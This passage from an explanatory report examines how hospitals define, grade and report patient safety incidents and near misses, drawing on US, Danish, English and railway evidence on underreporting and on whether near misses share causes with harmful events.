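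Hospitals must analyse sentinel events but do not have to report them to the Commission. An accredited hospital has 45 business days to work out the causes and draw up a plan to prevent a repeat. The event itself does not affect accreditation, but wilful failure to respond to it can. The Commission tells its inspectors not to look for sentinel events during their visits.

The drawback is that the Commission cannot tell how often sentinel events happen. It received 1,411 reports in 2023, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *10 most common sentinel events in 2023*, and warned that these were a small portion of all sentinel events and should not be used to judge trends. Requiring hospitals to report does not guarantee that they will, either. *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, by the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human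 Services (HHS OIG), raises concerns that hospitals do not consistently follow federal and state reporting requirements.

### Grades of harm from A to I

A third approach is to grade every incident and then decide which grades matter. The best-known US scale comes from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention, or NCC MERP (2022). The earlier example of the blood pressure tablets can illustrate its nine categories.

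| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances that could cause an error | Weak and strong tablets sit side by side in similar boxes |
| B | An error that did not reach the patient | A nurse notices the strong tablets before giving them |
| C | An error that reached the patient without harm | The patient swallows one and is fine |
| D | An error that needed monitoring to confirm that it did no harm, or treatment to prevent harm | Staff check the patient's blood pressure all night, and it stays normal |
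| E | Temporary harm that needed treatment | The patient faints and needs fluids |
| F | Temporary harm that led to a hospital stay or a longer one | The patient stays two extra days |
| G | Permanent harm | The patient's kidneys never fully recover |
| H | Treatment needed to keep the patient alive | Staff resuscitate the patient |
| I | Death | The patient dies |

WHO's framework leaves open whether an error of omission reaches the patient. Under NCC MERP's index it always does, so a forgotten dose is at least category C.

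The council designed the index for tracking errors, so it contains no reporting threshold. A regulator can set one by picking a letter, but the choice is difficult because definitions of harm differ. The Joint Commission and National Quality Forum (NQF) offer a conversion table that equates categories E to I with NQF's concept of serious harm. But an "intervention" under NCC MERP can be as small as a change in therapy, whereas NQF's definition requires major treatment or trouble with everyday tasks. A patient whose dizziness passes once a doctor lowers the next dose belongs in category E. A hospital would report this case if it used the conversion table, but not if it used NQF's definition.

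Grading also requires judgements that people make inconsistently. Choosing between grades F and G depends on whether the harm will last, which staff may not know for months. The Korean nurses studied by Lee and colleagues agreed poorly on how severe harm was, and only slightly better on how long it would last (kappa 0.28). Such disagreement matters most when the grade determines whether a hospital has broken the law.

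### Forms for incidents, near misses and unsafe conditions

The Common Formats, a set of standard reporting forms, have no severity threshold. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US federal research agency, developed them so that hospitals could pool their reports. AHRQ (2024) divides patient safety concerns into three groups: incidents, which reached the patient, with or without harm; near misses, which did not reach the patient; and unsafe conditions, which are circumstances that make an event more likely. AHRQ's definition of "incident" is narrower than WHO's, but its "unsafe condition" group clearly covers hazards such as the broken defibrillator.

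The forms combine fixed fields, which a computer can count, with a written account, which explains what happened. AHRQ has versions for hospitals, nursing homes and community pharmacies, and a newer one for diagnostic errors. It shortened the hospital version so that it takes less work to fill in, and marked a core set of fields as required. In 2024 AHRQ completed a separate set of forms for reviewers who search medical records. Hospitals can use these to estimate rates of harm without depending on what staff chose to report.

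HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) found that about half of the organisations that collect confidential reports from hospitals (23 of 44) used some version of the Common Formats. Of the five such organisations that the inspector general's staff interviewed, four had modified the forms and the fifth did not use them. AHRQ is also in a weak position to improve this, because its staff fell from roughly 300 in early 2025 to 74 in July 2026 (AJMC, 2026).

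### Legal privilege in the United States

These reports go to "patient safety organisations", which exist because of the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Congress passed the Act after *To Err Is Human* to reduce the fear that a candid report would be used as evidence in a lawsuit. Hospitals can choose to work with one of these organisations, which analyse the reports and advise their members. Regulators, accreditors and health insurers cannot run one, which keeps the reports away from the bodies best placed to punish a hospital.

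When a hospital collects information or writes an analysis in order to send it to its patient safety organisation, and then sends it, the law treats that material as privileged. With limited exceptions, nobody can obtain it by subpoena or through disclosure before a trial. The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record, bills or other original documents. A family that sues over a wrong drug can therefore obtain the chart showing which drug the nurse gave, but not the hospital's report to the organisation on why the nurse gave it.

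Hospitals that take part tend to value the arrangement. In the inspector general's earlier study, *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019), 80 percent of them said the feedback had helped prevent further events, though this is their own opinion and concerns local benefits. The national results are much poorer. Patient safety organisations can pass reports to a federal database after a contractor removes identifying details, but only three did so in 2022. The database received 200,110 reports that year, while one organisation told HHS OIG that it alone collects 500,000 a year.

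One reason is that submitting data costs money and brings little benefit, since the published analyses mostly show broad trends. Another is mistrust, because state inspectors have sometimes asked hospitals for privileged material and some state courts have read the privilege narrowly. Hospitals also fear that other federal agencies will see what they submit and penalise them. HHS OIG based its 2025 findings largely on interviews with five patient safety organisations, four hospitals and a few experts, so the findings don't show how common these fears are. Its 2019 study gives a better indication, with about a quarter of participating hospitals saying they found the uncertainty over legal protection challenging.

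Patient advocates worry, conversely, that the privilege protects too much. They told the HHS inspector general that a hospital might report an event to its patient safety organisation solely to keep the details from the family. The inspector general did not establish whether this happens. The original records remain available, but a family may not know what to look for in them without the hospital's analysis.

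With two channels, hospitals also report some events twice. Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people, uses the data hospitals send it on patients' falls to adjust what it pays them. A patient safety organisation told the inspector general that these data are of little use for preventing falls, so its members have to collect another set. By March 2026, AHRQ had carried out two of the four recommendations in HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program*, on involving patients and on explaining how it protects the data, according to the report's page. The recommendation to align definitions of harm was still open.

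### Denmark's duty without sanctions

Danish law protects the person who files a report, rather than the document itself as in US law. Under a law in force since 2004, employers, regulators and courts may not punish health professionals for what they report about an unintended event. The Danish Society for Patient Safety (2024), which helped create the system, describes Denmark as the first country to introduce one of this kind. In *The Danish patient safety experience*, Lundgaard, Raboel and colleagues (2005) call the talks the Society hosted among interested groups an important step towards agreement.

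The Danish system is meant for learning, but reporting to it is required by law. In 2010 the duty expanded beyond hospitals to include general practice, ambulance services, pharmacies and local authorities, according to sundhed.dk's *Lovgrundlag for utilsigtede hændelser*, an official guide to the rules. Patients and relatives have been able to report since 2011.

In July 2023 the government narrowed the duty. The current order, Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse om rapportering af utilsigtede hændelser i sundhedsvæsenet m.v.*, took effect in May 2025 and keeps the narrower version. Professionals must report an event within seven days if it had, or could have had, serious or fatal consequences for the patient. They must report other events only if they judge that a report could help others learn. For example, a nurse who catches a tenfold overdose of morphine before the patient receives it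 must report it, but a nurse who gives a vitamin pill an hour late need not, unless the delay points to a wider problem.

The Danish rule treats potential harm the same as actual harm, so reporting depends much less on luck than it would under an outcome test. Reporters must instead judge what could have happened, and two nurses may disagree. An authority would also find it almost impossible to prove that somebody had wrongly judged an event uninformative, so the clause would be a poor basis for fines. Under the narrower duty, analysts may miss a fault that shows up mainly in many small errors.

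When the government consulted on the reporting system in 2024, the Danish Society for Patient Safety warned that without the duty to report, the health service would lose its shared language for learning and slowly become less open. The 2025 order kept the duty but moved the national database from the Danish Patient Safety Authority, which also supervises health professionals, to one of the regional councils. Local bodies analyse each report first and pass it on within 90 days, without the names of staff or patients. Whatever the motive, the move resembles the US decision in the 1970s to take pilots' confidential reports away from their regulator.

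### Why England stopped using severity to trigger investigations

English hospitals record incidents of every severity in one national service, Learn from Patient Safety Events, which replaced the older system for England and Wales. They record Never Events in the same service under a separate heading. Hospitals do not have to fully investigate every incident they record, and since 2022 even a severe outcome does not automatically require a full investigation.

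Hospitals used to have to investigate every "serious incident", a category that depended largely on how badly the patient was harmed. In August 2022, NHS England introduced the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, which abolished the category. Each hospital now uses its own records to identify the problems it most needs to understand, and plans its investigations around them. Some incidents still automatically trigger an investigation, chiefly Never Events and deaths probably caused by problems in care.

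The argument for the change is that severity poorly predicts how much a hospital will learn from an investigation. A hospital with thirty severe falls in a year had to investigate all thirty, and the last few reports were likely to repeat the recommendations of the first few. Its investigators might then have no time for a near miss with a new type of infusion pump. Requiring an investigation of every severe incident may also tempt a busy hospital to grade one as moderate to avoid weeks of work. NHS England now wants whatever replaces Never Events to follow the same principle, and plans to put resources where they have the greatest potential for improvement.

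The new framework gives hospitals much discretion, which they could use to avoid embarrassing investigations. Outsiders also lose a simple check, since they can no longer count the severe incidents and ask for a report on each. A bereaved family may find it hard to accept that the hospital has learned enough from other people's cases. England can take these risks partly because it handles accountability separately. Hospitals must still notify the care regulator of certain incidents and be open with patients they have harmed, whether or not they investigate.

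## How many patient safety incidents go unreported, and why?

Hospital staff usually report less than 15 percent of the incidents that harm patients, according to studies that looked for harm by other means and then checked for reports. The figure depends heavily on what the researchers count as harm. Hospital staff often use a narrower definition, which is the most common reason hospitals give for the missing reports.

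### Finding what nobody reported

To measure a capture rate, researchers need a second source of information about the same patients, usually a review of their records. *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents in an NHS hospital* (Sari, Sheldon and colleagues, 2007) reviewed the files of 1,006 admissions to a large English hospital in early 2004. Five nurses screened the files for 18 warning signs, such as an unplanned return to the operating theatre. Three doctors then studied the 448 files with at least one sign and decided whether an incident had occurred. The team then checked the hospital's reporting system for the same admissions. When two reviewers read the same file, they agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.67 for the nurses and 0.76 for the doctors.

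A trigger tool is a quicker form of record review. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten*, tested one from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement. Nurses or pharmacists scan a patient's file for "triggers", such as an antidote, an abnormal laboratory result or an order to stop a drug. If they find an antidote, they read on to find out why the patient needed it, because an antidote alone does not prove harm. A doctor then confirms or rejects each suspected event.

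Classen and colleagues applied the tool to 795 patients at three large US hospitals with well-established safety programmes. At one of the hospitals, a separate team also reviewed all the records of the same patients. Compared with that fuller review, the tool identified 94.9 percent of the patients who had suffered an adverse event and wrongly flagged nobody. Voluntary reports identified none of these patients. The institute that developed the tool partly funded the study and had ties to all the researchers. This is a reason for caution about the tool's accuracy, but it matters less for the finding about reports, because staff had reported only 4 of the 393 events in the study. Even if half of the events the tool found were mistakes, the share reported would still be only about 2 percent.

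Record review is slow and expensive, and the reviewers often cannot question the people involved, as *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* points out. It also misses anything that nobody wrote down. If a nurse gives the wrong dose and records the right one, the file will look normal. *What are incident reports telling us?* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2015) therefore combined an audit of records at two Australian hospitals with observation of nurses giving patients their drugs. According to Macquarie University's *Medication error reporting not indicative of patient safety*, the researchers saw errors in 27.4 percent of drug administrations, and clinically important errors in 10.2 percent. Staff had reported none of the errors.

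Most of these studies cover a few hospitals each, but the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) used national samples. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), reviewers examined the records of 780 randomly chosen Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008 and found 302 harmful events. HHS OIG described each event to the hospital and asked whether its reporting system had a record of it. Hospitals answered for 293 events. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* repeated the exercise for patients who left hospital in October 2018.

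The earliest of the studies, *The Incident Reporting System Does Not Detect Adverse Drug Events* (Cullen and colleagues, 1995), looked for harm from drugs in five units of a teaching hospital over about six months in 1993.

| Study | What the researchers looked for | Events | Events with a report | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cullen and colleagues | Harm from drugs | 54 | 3 | 6% |
| Sari and colleagues | All incidents, harmful or not | 324 | 54 | 17% |
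| Sari and colleagues | Harmful incidents only | 136 | 6 | 4% |
| Classen and colleagues | Physical injury from care | 393 | 4 | 1% |
| HHS OIG, patients of 2008 | Any harm from care | 293 | 40 | 14% |
| HHS OIG, patients of 2018 | Any harm from care | 266 | 94, including events found by other means | 35% |

The percentages are not directly comparable. The 324 incidents in the English study include 85 unplanned readmissions and other events that not every hospital expects its staff to report. Staff had reported 39 percent (54 of 139) of the kinds of incident they were always supposed to report, compared with 17 percent of all incidents.

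The rise from 14 to 35 percent in the national samples probably overstates the improvement. The later figure includes harm that hospitals discovered through their own record reviews and electronic monitoring, while the earlier one covers only incident reporting systems. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that record reviews had flagged 54 percent of the captured events and real-time monitors 40 percent. The headline finding that hospitals missed "half" of the harm refers to the 49 percent of events they were known to have missed. For another 16 percent, the inspector general could not tell whether hospitals had captured the event.

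Staff were no better at reporting serious harm. They reported 2 of the 26 serious or life-threatening events that Cullen and colleagues studied. In the 2008 national sample, they reported 2 of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient. In Classen and colleagues' study, they reported 2 of the 33 events that caused permanent harm, required life-saving treatment or ended in death. The 2018 sample showed no sign that hospitals captured severe events more often than events that caused temporary harm.

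These results count against the Institute of Medicine's view that deaths and serious injuries are easy to identify and hard to conceal. Staff can easily attribute a death in hospital to the patient's illness, even though the death itself is hard to conceal. The unreported deaths in the 2008 sample included one from septic shock after an infection caught in hospital, and four from bleeding in patients on blood-thinning drugs. Many of these patients were presumably old and very ill, and staff may not have thought of their deaths as "incidents". A reporting threshold set at grave harm therefore doesn't guarantee that an authority will hear about most of it.

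### Events that staff do not regard as reportable

HHS OIG asked hospital administrators why each unreported event in the 2008 sample had not been reported. The administrators thought that staff had not perceived the event as reportable in 62 percent of all sampled events, or about 72 percent of the unreported ones. The most common reasons were that nobody had made a visible error (12 percent of all events), that the harm was an expected outcome or side effect (12 percent), and that the harm was slight or staff had corrected it (11 percent).

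Staff had reported every patient fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters, such as infections. A fall happens at a particular moment and looks like something going wrong, whereas a catheter infection develops over days and is common enough for staff to regard it as a normal part of hospital care.

Administrators said that staff usually do report events like the remaining 25 percent. If staff had reported all of them, without changing their idea of what to report, the capture rate would have risen from 14 to 38 percent, and more than 60 percent of the harm would still have gone unreported.

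Definitions were still the main reason that harm to patients went unreported in 2018. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* reports that staff did not consider 46 percent of the missed events to be harm, and that it was not standard practice to record another 16 percent. Several hospitals required a report only if the patient died or suffered serious injury, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. Hospitals conceded that they should have captured 8 percent of the missed events.

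Not all of this is clearly underreporting. The inspector general's definition of harm covers every undesirable outcome of care that the patient's disease did not cause, "regardless of preventability, severity or cause" (quoted in BenefitsPRO, 2025). A known reaction to a correctly chosen antibiotic is harm under this definition, but arguably not an incident under WHO's, which covers only unnecessary harm. Reviewers judged that better care could have prevented 43 percent of the harm in the 2018 sample, so a nurse who believed that incident reports are for mistakes could have left out more than half of the events in good faith. The published capture rates are the right figures for a hospital that wants to reduce all harm, including harm that doctors currently accept as a side effect, but they may make reporting look worse than it is to a hospital that wants to know about errors.

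Evidence also suggests that staff leave out events they know to be reportable. Cullen and colleagues asked administrators, nurse leaders and staff nurses to vote on whether each case of harm from a drug should be reported and whether it would be in practice. All three groups agreed that most cases should be reported but that staff would rarely do so. The inspector general's explanations, by contrast, came from administrators, about two years after the events. It is easier for an administrator to say that staff misunderstood the rules than that they were afraid or overworked. Administrators also said that 9 percent of the events went unreported because they were not on the hospital's mandatory list, yet none of the 34 hospitals that the inspector general's staff interviewed had such a list. The 72 percent figure is therefore probably best treated as an upper estimate of how much definitions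 matter.

Hospitals fail to report some events even when the law requires it and written criteria define which events qualify. Of the 94 events that hospitals captured in the 2018 sample, 15 met the criteria for mandatory reporting to a state, the federal system for tracking infections, or both. HHS OIG found that hospitals had reported five of the 15. Two of the unreported events contributed to patients' deaths. In one of these, a patient with dying intestinal tissue waited five days for surgery, and the hospital could not say whether it had told the state.

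Fifteen events are too few for a reliable national rate, but some of the explanations are informative. One hospital did not report a bowel infection because its staff believed the patient had it on admission. The inspector general's doctors concluded that it developed more than three days after admission. When the duty to report depends on when an infection began, staff can honestly disagree, and a hospital can choose the answer that lets it avoid reporting.

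In the 2008 sample, 35 events met the criteria for mandatory reporting to a state, but states received reports of only three. In most cases the hospital had not identified the event. A duty to report to an outside authority can only work for events that the organisation has noticed and recorded internally.

In 2012 the inspector general recommended that federal agencies publish a list of potentially reportable events to educate hospital staff, and the agencies agreed. In 2025 the inspector general was still asking them to align their definitions of harm, because an event that one hospital would record might not count at another.

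### Lack of time, fear and lack of feedback

When researchers ask staff why they do not report, staff mention working conditions more than definitions. *Analysis of Patient Safety Incident reporting system* surveyed about 225 critical care nurses in South Africa, of whom 35 had never used their unit's reporting system. Seventeen of the 35 said they were afraid, ten said nobody reacted to reports, and eight said they were too busy. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* also identifies punishment as a major deterrent, along with workload and the lack of a visible response to earlier reports.

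General practice in England is an extreme case of under-reporting. *Is the future of general practice safe for patients?* counts 8,383 reported incidents in the year to September 2017, an average of about one per practice. Staff in London told interviewers that they had too little time to report and saw few benefits in it.

Surveys like these show which reasons people are willing to give for not reporting, but not how many more reports a hospital would receive if it removed the cause. Comparing hospitals gives a rough idea. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, compared the reporting rates of English hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, with the results of a national staff survey. The table shows how strongly each answer correlated with a higher reporting rate, from −1 to 1.

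| What staff said about their trust | Correlation with its reporting rate |
|---|---|
| It encourages reporting | 0.26 |
| It tells staff about incidents | 0.23 |
| It explains what changed after reports | 0.20 |
| It keeps reports confidential | 0.17 |
| It punishes people involved in incidents | −0.18 |

The correlations are in the expected directions but weak. Even the strongest accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in how trusts rank on reporting. Causation may also run the other way, since a trust that receives many reports has more feedback to give its staff. Confidentiality and feedback probably help, but this study gives little reason to think they would raise a capture rate from 10 percent to anywhere near 100.

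Some incidents go unreported because nobody notices them. A nurse who misreads a label and gives the wrong drug may never find out. Some infections and blood clots appear only after the patient has gone home. In the 2018 sample, hospitals said that 20 percent of the missed events were hard to distinguish from the patient's underlying disease. Promising confidentiality would not get such incidents reported. To find them, hospitals have to search records or use automatic monitoring, much as an AI developer would have to search its logs.

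### Estimating the incidents that nobody found

The capture rates in the first table are probably still too high, because record review also misses incidents and the denominators include only those that somebody found. Capture-recapture is a method for estimating how many were missed. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and checking what share of the next catch is marked.

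Suppose that a hospital's staff file 60 reports in a year. Reviewers find 200 incidents in the files for the same year, and 20 of these are also among the 60 reports. Reports therefore cover 20 out of 200, or 10 percent, of the incidents that the reviewers found. If they cover the same share of all incidents, the total is

60 × 200 / 20 = 600

and the capture rate is 60 out of 600, or 10 percent. The two methods together found 240 different incidents (60 + 200 − 20), so the estimate implies that another 360 escaped both.

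The calculation assumes that reviewers are no more likely to find a reported incident than an unreported one. That is often wrong, because a conspicuous event such as a fall is likely to produce both a report and a clear note in the file. Suppose the hospital has 600 incidents, and again staff report 60 and reviewers find 200, but this time 50 incidents appear in both sets because both methods mostly find conspicuous events. The formula now gives 60 × 200 / 50 = 240, and a larger overlap would lower the estimate further. The hospital would conclude that staff report 25 percent of incidents when they actually report 10 percent.

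The estimate can also be too high. If a pharmacist stops a wrong prescription before anyone acts on it, there may be a report but nothing in the patient's file. A reviewer may also not realise that a report and a note describe the same event. Both problems reduce the overlap between reports and files, which inflates the estimated total.

Making a separate estimate for each type of incident partly solves this problem, because falls are then compared only with other falls. Sari and colleagues did not use capture-recapture, but they published the counts it requires. The last two columns below show the results of applying the formula to their figures.

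| Type of incident | Found by review | Reported | Both | Estimated total | Estimated capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 48 | 29 | 25 | 56 | 52% |
| Drug problems | 19 | 7 | 2 | 67 | 11% |
| Pressure ulcers | 13 | 3 | 3 | 13 | 23% |
| All types that staff should always report | 118 | 54 | 33 | 193 | 28% |

The capture rate for all these types together drops from the 39 percent that Sari and colleagues' counts imply to an estimated 28 percent. Even 28 percent is probably too high, because the combined calculation mixes conspicuous patient falls with less visible drug problems. Estimating each type separately and adding the results gives about 220 incidents rather than 193, even assuming that the types with no reports had no hidden incidents.

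The estimate for drug problems is very sensitive to chance because only two incidents appeared in both sources. One more match would have reduced it from 67 to 44, and one fewer would have raised it to 133. A hospital would need a much larger sample before relying on such an estimate. Classen and colleagues' published figures can't be used for this calculation. The totals for their three methods add up to exactly 393, so either no event was found by more than one method or they credited each event to a single method.

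No version of the formula can count incidents that neither source could have revealed. If a nurse unknowingly gives the wrong dose and records the right one, neither staff nor reviewers can detect the error, and the estimate will be the same however many such incidents there are.

### What the number of reports can and cannot show

The number of reports a hospital files is its number of incidents multiplied by its capture rate, the share of incidents that staff report, so reports can rise while the hospital becomes safer. Suppose a hospital has 600 incidents in a year and staff report 10 percent of them, which gives 60 reports. The next year the hospital reduces incidents to 500, and staff report 20 percent because they have seen the improvements, which gives 100 reports.

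England's national system received about 67,000 reports from acute hospitals between 2003 and 2005, and almost 1.1 million in 2013, according to Howell and colleagues. More complete reporting must explain much of this growth, because care cannot plausibly have become many times more dangerous in a decade. Falling counts are also ambiguous on their own. Minnesota's drop from 624 to 589 reportable events may reflect safer care, less complete reporting or chance.

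There is little evidence for the further claim that a high reporting rate is a sign of a safe hospital. Some people make this claim on the theory that staff who report freely also learn more. Across the English trusts, Howell and colleagues found no significant association between reporting rates and either mortality or patients' satisfaction with their care. In their summary, they link more reporting to fewer negligence claims, but their own analysis shows no significant link between claims and the overall reporting rate.

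Westbrook and colleagues compared incident reports with errors that researchers had found themselves, which is a better test than comparing reports with mortality. Westbrook explains in Hospital + Healthcare's *Medication Error Reporting Doesn't Indicate Patient Safety* that the hospital with more incident reports had fewer actual prescribing errors. With only two hospitals, this could easily be a coincidence. It shows that ranking hospitals by number of reports can put them in the wrong order, but not that hospitals with more reports are generally safer.

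Mortality is a crude measure of safety, because very few incidents are fatal. Only 0.17 percent of the English reports in 2011 concerned a death. Reporting rates could therefore contain information about safety even without a link to mortality. But Howell and colleagues' advice not to judge hospitals by these rates seems right, also because hospitals can improve their standing by reporting less if a regulator treats a high count as a bad sign.

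Report counts are also a poor guide to which problems are most common. In Sari and colleagues' study, 29 of the 54 reports were about falls and 7 were about drug problems. Yet capture-recapture estimates suggest that drug problems may have been at least as common as falls, although the small overlap makes this uncertain. Administrators told the US inspector general they worried that this kind of distortion would direct money to sudden, visible events like falls instead of slower ones like blood clots.

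Administrators nevertheless valued the reports, mainly for what staff wrote in them. A patient's file may show that a nurse gave the wrong tablet, but it rarely records that the ward was short of staff or that two boxes looked alike. Reports are a good source of such details even when they cover a small share of incidents, because a single account can reveal a hazard.

Reviews of medical records found harm in roughly a quarter of hospitalised Medicare patients in both 2008 and 2018, so a large hospital that files almost no reports is much more likely to be underreporting than to be exceptionally safe.

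## Are near misses worth reporting?

Near misses are worth reporting if somebody has the time to pick out the few that reveal a new hazard. But we lack evidence that collecting them has made patients safer, and researchers have seldom tested the main theory behind the practice. Policymakers have begun to apply the idea to AI anyway, and US federal guidance of October 2026 defines a "control near-miss".

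### The arguments for reporting them

In *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps*, Barach and Small (2000) argued to doctors that near misses are worth reporting. They had reviewed 25 reporting systems outside medicine and interviewed people who designed and ran them. They gave four reasons: near misses have the same causes as harmful events, are easier to admit, are common enough to analyse statistically, and show how people recover from errors.

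Barach and Small put near misses at 3 to 300 times as common as harmful events, and the National Academies put them at 7 to 100 times. Near misses are surely more common, but these ranges are too wide to show by how much. Definitions probably explain part of the spread, since Barach and Small count any event that could have caused harm but did not, which includes what WHO calls no-harm incidents. If a hospital loses two patients a year to drug errors, too few to show a pattern, even the low end would give it more cases to study.

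A harmful event shows which safeguards failed, while a near miss also shows one that worked. If a nurse catches the wrong blood pressure tablets because of their colour, the hospital learns that colour helps and can ask the manufacturer to make the colours more distinct. *Near Misses as Signals of System Vulnerability in Thoracic Surgery* (2026) makes a similar argument about surgery, where death and complication rates do not show whether staff noticed a deteriorating patient in time. But successful catches do not show how reliable the safeguard is. Nurses who catch 60 wrong tablets may miss another 6 or 600, and the hospital can only find out from the incidents that reached patients.

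A nurse who reports a near miss has no injured patient to feel guilty about and little reason to fear a lawsuit. Investigators also judge the event more fairly, because people who know that a patient died tend to see the earlier mistakes as more obvious than they were. But near misses become harder to report as they get more serious, and the serious ones are probably those that analysts most want to read about. *Resilience vs. vulnerability* (Jung, 2021), a study of radiation oncology, found that feeling safe to speak up affected reporting more when a near miss had come closer to causing harm.

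Near-miss reports are of little help unless near misses and harmful events have the same causes. Barach and Small make this true by definition, describing near misses as "indistinguishable from fully fledged adverse events in all but outcome". It is unclear how many of the events that staff report would fit that definition. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (2025) still treats shared causes as one of the foundations of incident reporting.

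### The accident triangle

The idea of shared causes goes back to H. W. Heinrich's *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). Heinrich estimated that of 330 similar accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a disabling injury. Writers on safety usually draw these numbers as a triangle with the disabling injury at the top.

*The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (Wright, 2002) reviews estimates of the ratio of near misses to injuries and deaths. Bird analysed 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies and found 600 incidents without visible damage, 30 with property damage and 10 minor injuries for every serious injury. West German records implied about 70,000 near accidents for every death. The ratio depends on the type of work. Railway maintenance crews, for example, tend to have either near misses or deaths, with few injuries in between.

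Halving the number of near misses would halve the number of deaths only if the ratio between them were stable. Many people take the triangle to mean that it is, but Wright cites oil industry figures that suggest it isn't. The correlation with deaths was 0.66 for injuries that kept people off work, but only 0.47 for injuries that put them on other duties. Companies also recorded the milder injuries inconsistently, which would weaken the correlation even if the underlying ratio were stable.

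Heinrich's evidence that small and large accidents share causes was a chart of 50,000 accidents in which the mix of causes looked similar at every level of severity. He allowed one cause per accident, apparently assigned all of them himself, and did not check whether anyone else would have chosen the same ones. Later editions left the chart out. The 1980 edition, with Dan Petersen and Nestor Roos as co-authors, rejected the idea of shared causes outright, citing accident statistics. Electricity accounted for 13 percent of deaths and permanent total disabilities but a negligible share of lesser injuries. Handling materials accounted for 25 percent of temporary total disabilities but only 6 percent of deaths and permanent total disabilities.

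Wright replies that the 1980 edition confuses how severe and frequent accidents are with what causes them. That seems logically right, since electrocutions and harmless shocks could have identical causes even if electricity is unusually deadly. But the figures still matter for running a reporting system, because an analyst who reads a thousand random reports of minor injuries will learn a lot about lifting and almost nothing about electricity, even if the minor and severe accidents of each type have similar causes.

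Andrew Hale, a safety researcher whose work Wright discusses, proposed a separate triangle for each type of event. At a Dutch chemical plant, he found that nearly all the injuries that led to lost working time happened during activities such as walking around the site or using the stairs. A plant like that could try to reduce its injury rate and learn nothing about preventing explosions. Hale's version seems the most defensible, and it implies that near misses are worth collecting when the same sequence of events could have ended in grave harm.

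This is hard to turn into a rule, because somebody has to judge how an event could have ended. A confidential reporting scheme on British railways asked staff to rate the potential consequences of the incidents they reported, and they rated about a third as potentially fatal. Staff may have exaggerated to get attention, or imagined everything going wrong at once. The scheme's administrators then tried a rating scale of their own, but it proved unreliable.

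Potential harm can also depend on things unrelated to the cause. If a train passes a red signal where the track layout rules out a collision, the railway records no potential for damage. Yet the driver may have missed the signal for the same reason as a driver at a busy junction. A rule that accepts only dangerous near misses would exclude the report from the safer track, although it is just as informative about why drivers miss signals.

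### A test on British railways

Wright tested the shared-cause idea with 240 incidents from one British train company. Of these, 17 killed or injured somebody, 25 caused damage and 198 were near misses. Wright assigned each incident one or more causes from a list of 21 factors, such as inattention, fatigue and poor equipment design, which gave 750 causes in total. If the idea is correct, each factor should make up about the same share of the causes at every level of severity.

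Eighteen of the 21 factors showed no significant difference, and Wright concluded that the results give qualified support to the idea. The table shows the three that differed, as shares of all causes assigned at each level.

| Factor | Deaths and injuries | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 16.6% | 6.9% |
| Errors in reasoning about an unfamiliar problem | 10.2% | 2.3% |
| Training | 7.7% | 0.7% |
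| All three | 34.5% | 9.9% |

The three exceptions among the 21 factors make up about a third of the causes of deaths and injuries but only a tenth of the causes of near misses. A company that set its priorities by near misses alone would have put training close to the bottom of its list.

The differences may come more from how the incidents were investigated than from the incidents themselves. Managers investigated the deaths and injuries, and they tend to look for failures of training and procedure, which they know how to fix. Drivers reported many of the near misses in confidence, and Wright interviewed them. People rarely notice their own errors of reasoning, so the drivers would seldom have mentioned them. This is a good reason not to treat the table as a refutation, but it is equally a reason to doubt the 18 factors that matched, because different methods of investigation could also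 hide real differences.

The statistical tests were also biased towards the shared-cause idea. The gravest group had only 17 incidents, so only a large difference in a factor would be significant. Wright also tightened the significance threshold to allow for the number of comparisons. That is the normal precaution when a researcher hopes to find a difference, but here it made agreement easier to find. When Wright sorted the 21 factors into four broad categories, none differed significantly, but two would have at the usual 5 percent threshold.

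*Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) later used Dutch data on trains that passed red signals and found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses. This result is clearer, but it covers a single type of event, where Hale's separate triangles would also predict a match. The railway evidence therefore gives some support to learning about red-signal accidents from red-signal near misses, but little to the broader belief that any large collection of harmless events reveals the causes of fatal ones.

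### What a pile of reports costs and contains

The Health Care Blog (2009) roughly estimated the cost of incident reporting, counting the time of everyone who writes, reads and acts on reports. At $60 an hour, the cost was $1.6 million a year for one hospital. For the whole United States, it was $2.4 billion for 30 million reports, or 80 minutes and $80 per report. According to the blog, most of this money was wasted because the reports yielded few useful insights. These figures are one insider's guesses, but near misses are so numerous that reporting them would be expensive unless the cost per report were far lower than estimated.

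The work of reading reports matters more because many of them repeat what a hospital already knows. The fortieth account of a nurse catching a mix-up between the same lookalike tablets adds little to the third, but somebody has to read it to find that out. The backlog also slows the hospital's replies, which discourages nurses who have something new to report.

Reported near misses are an unrepresentative sample of those that happen. Mueller writes in *What is Near-Miss Reporting?* that a large US patient safety organisation has received more than 5 million reports. About two thirds concerned events that reached the patient, and only 15 percent concerned near misses. Mueller puts near misses at 10 to 100 times as common as actual events. Even at the lower figure, staff would be roughly 44 times less likely to report a near miss than an event that reached a patient.

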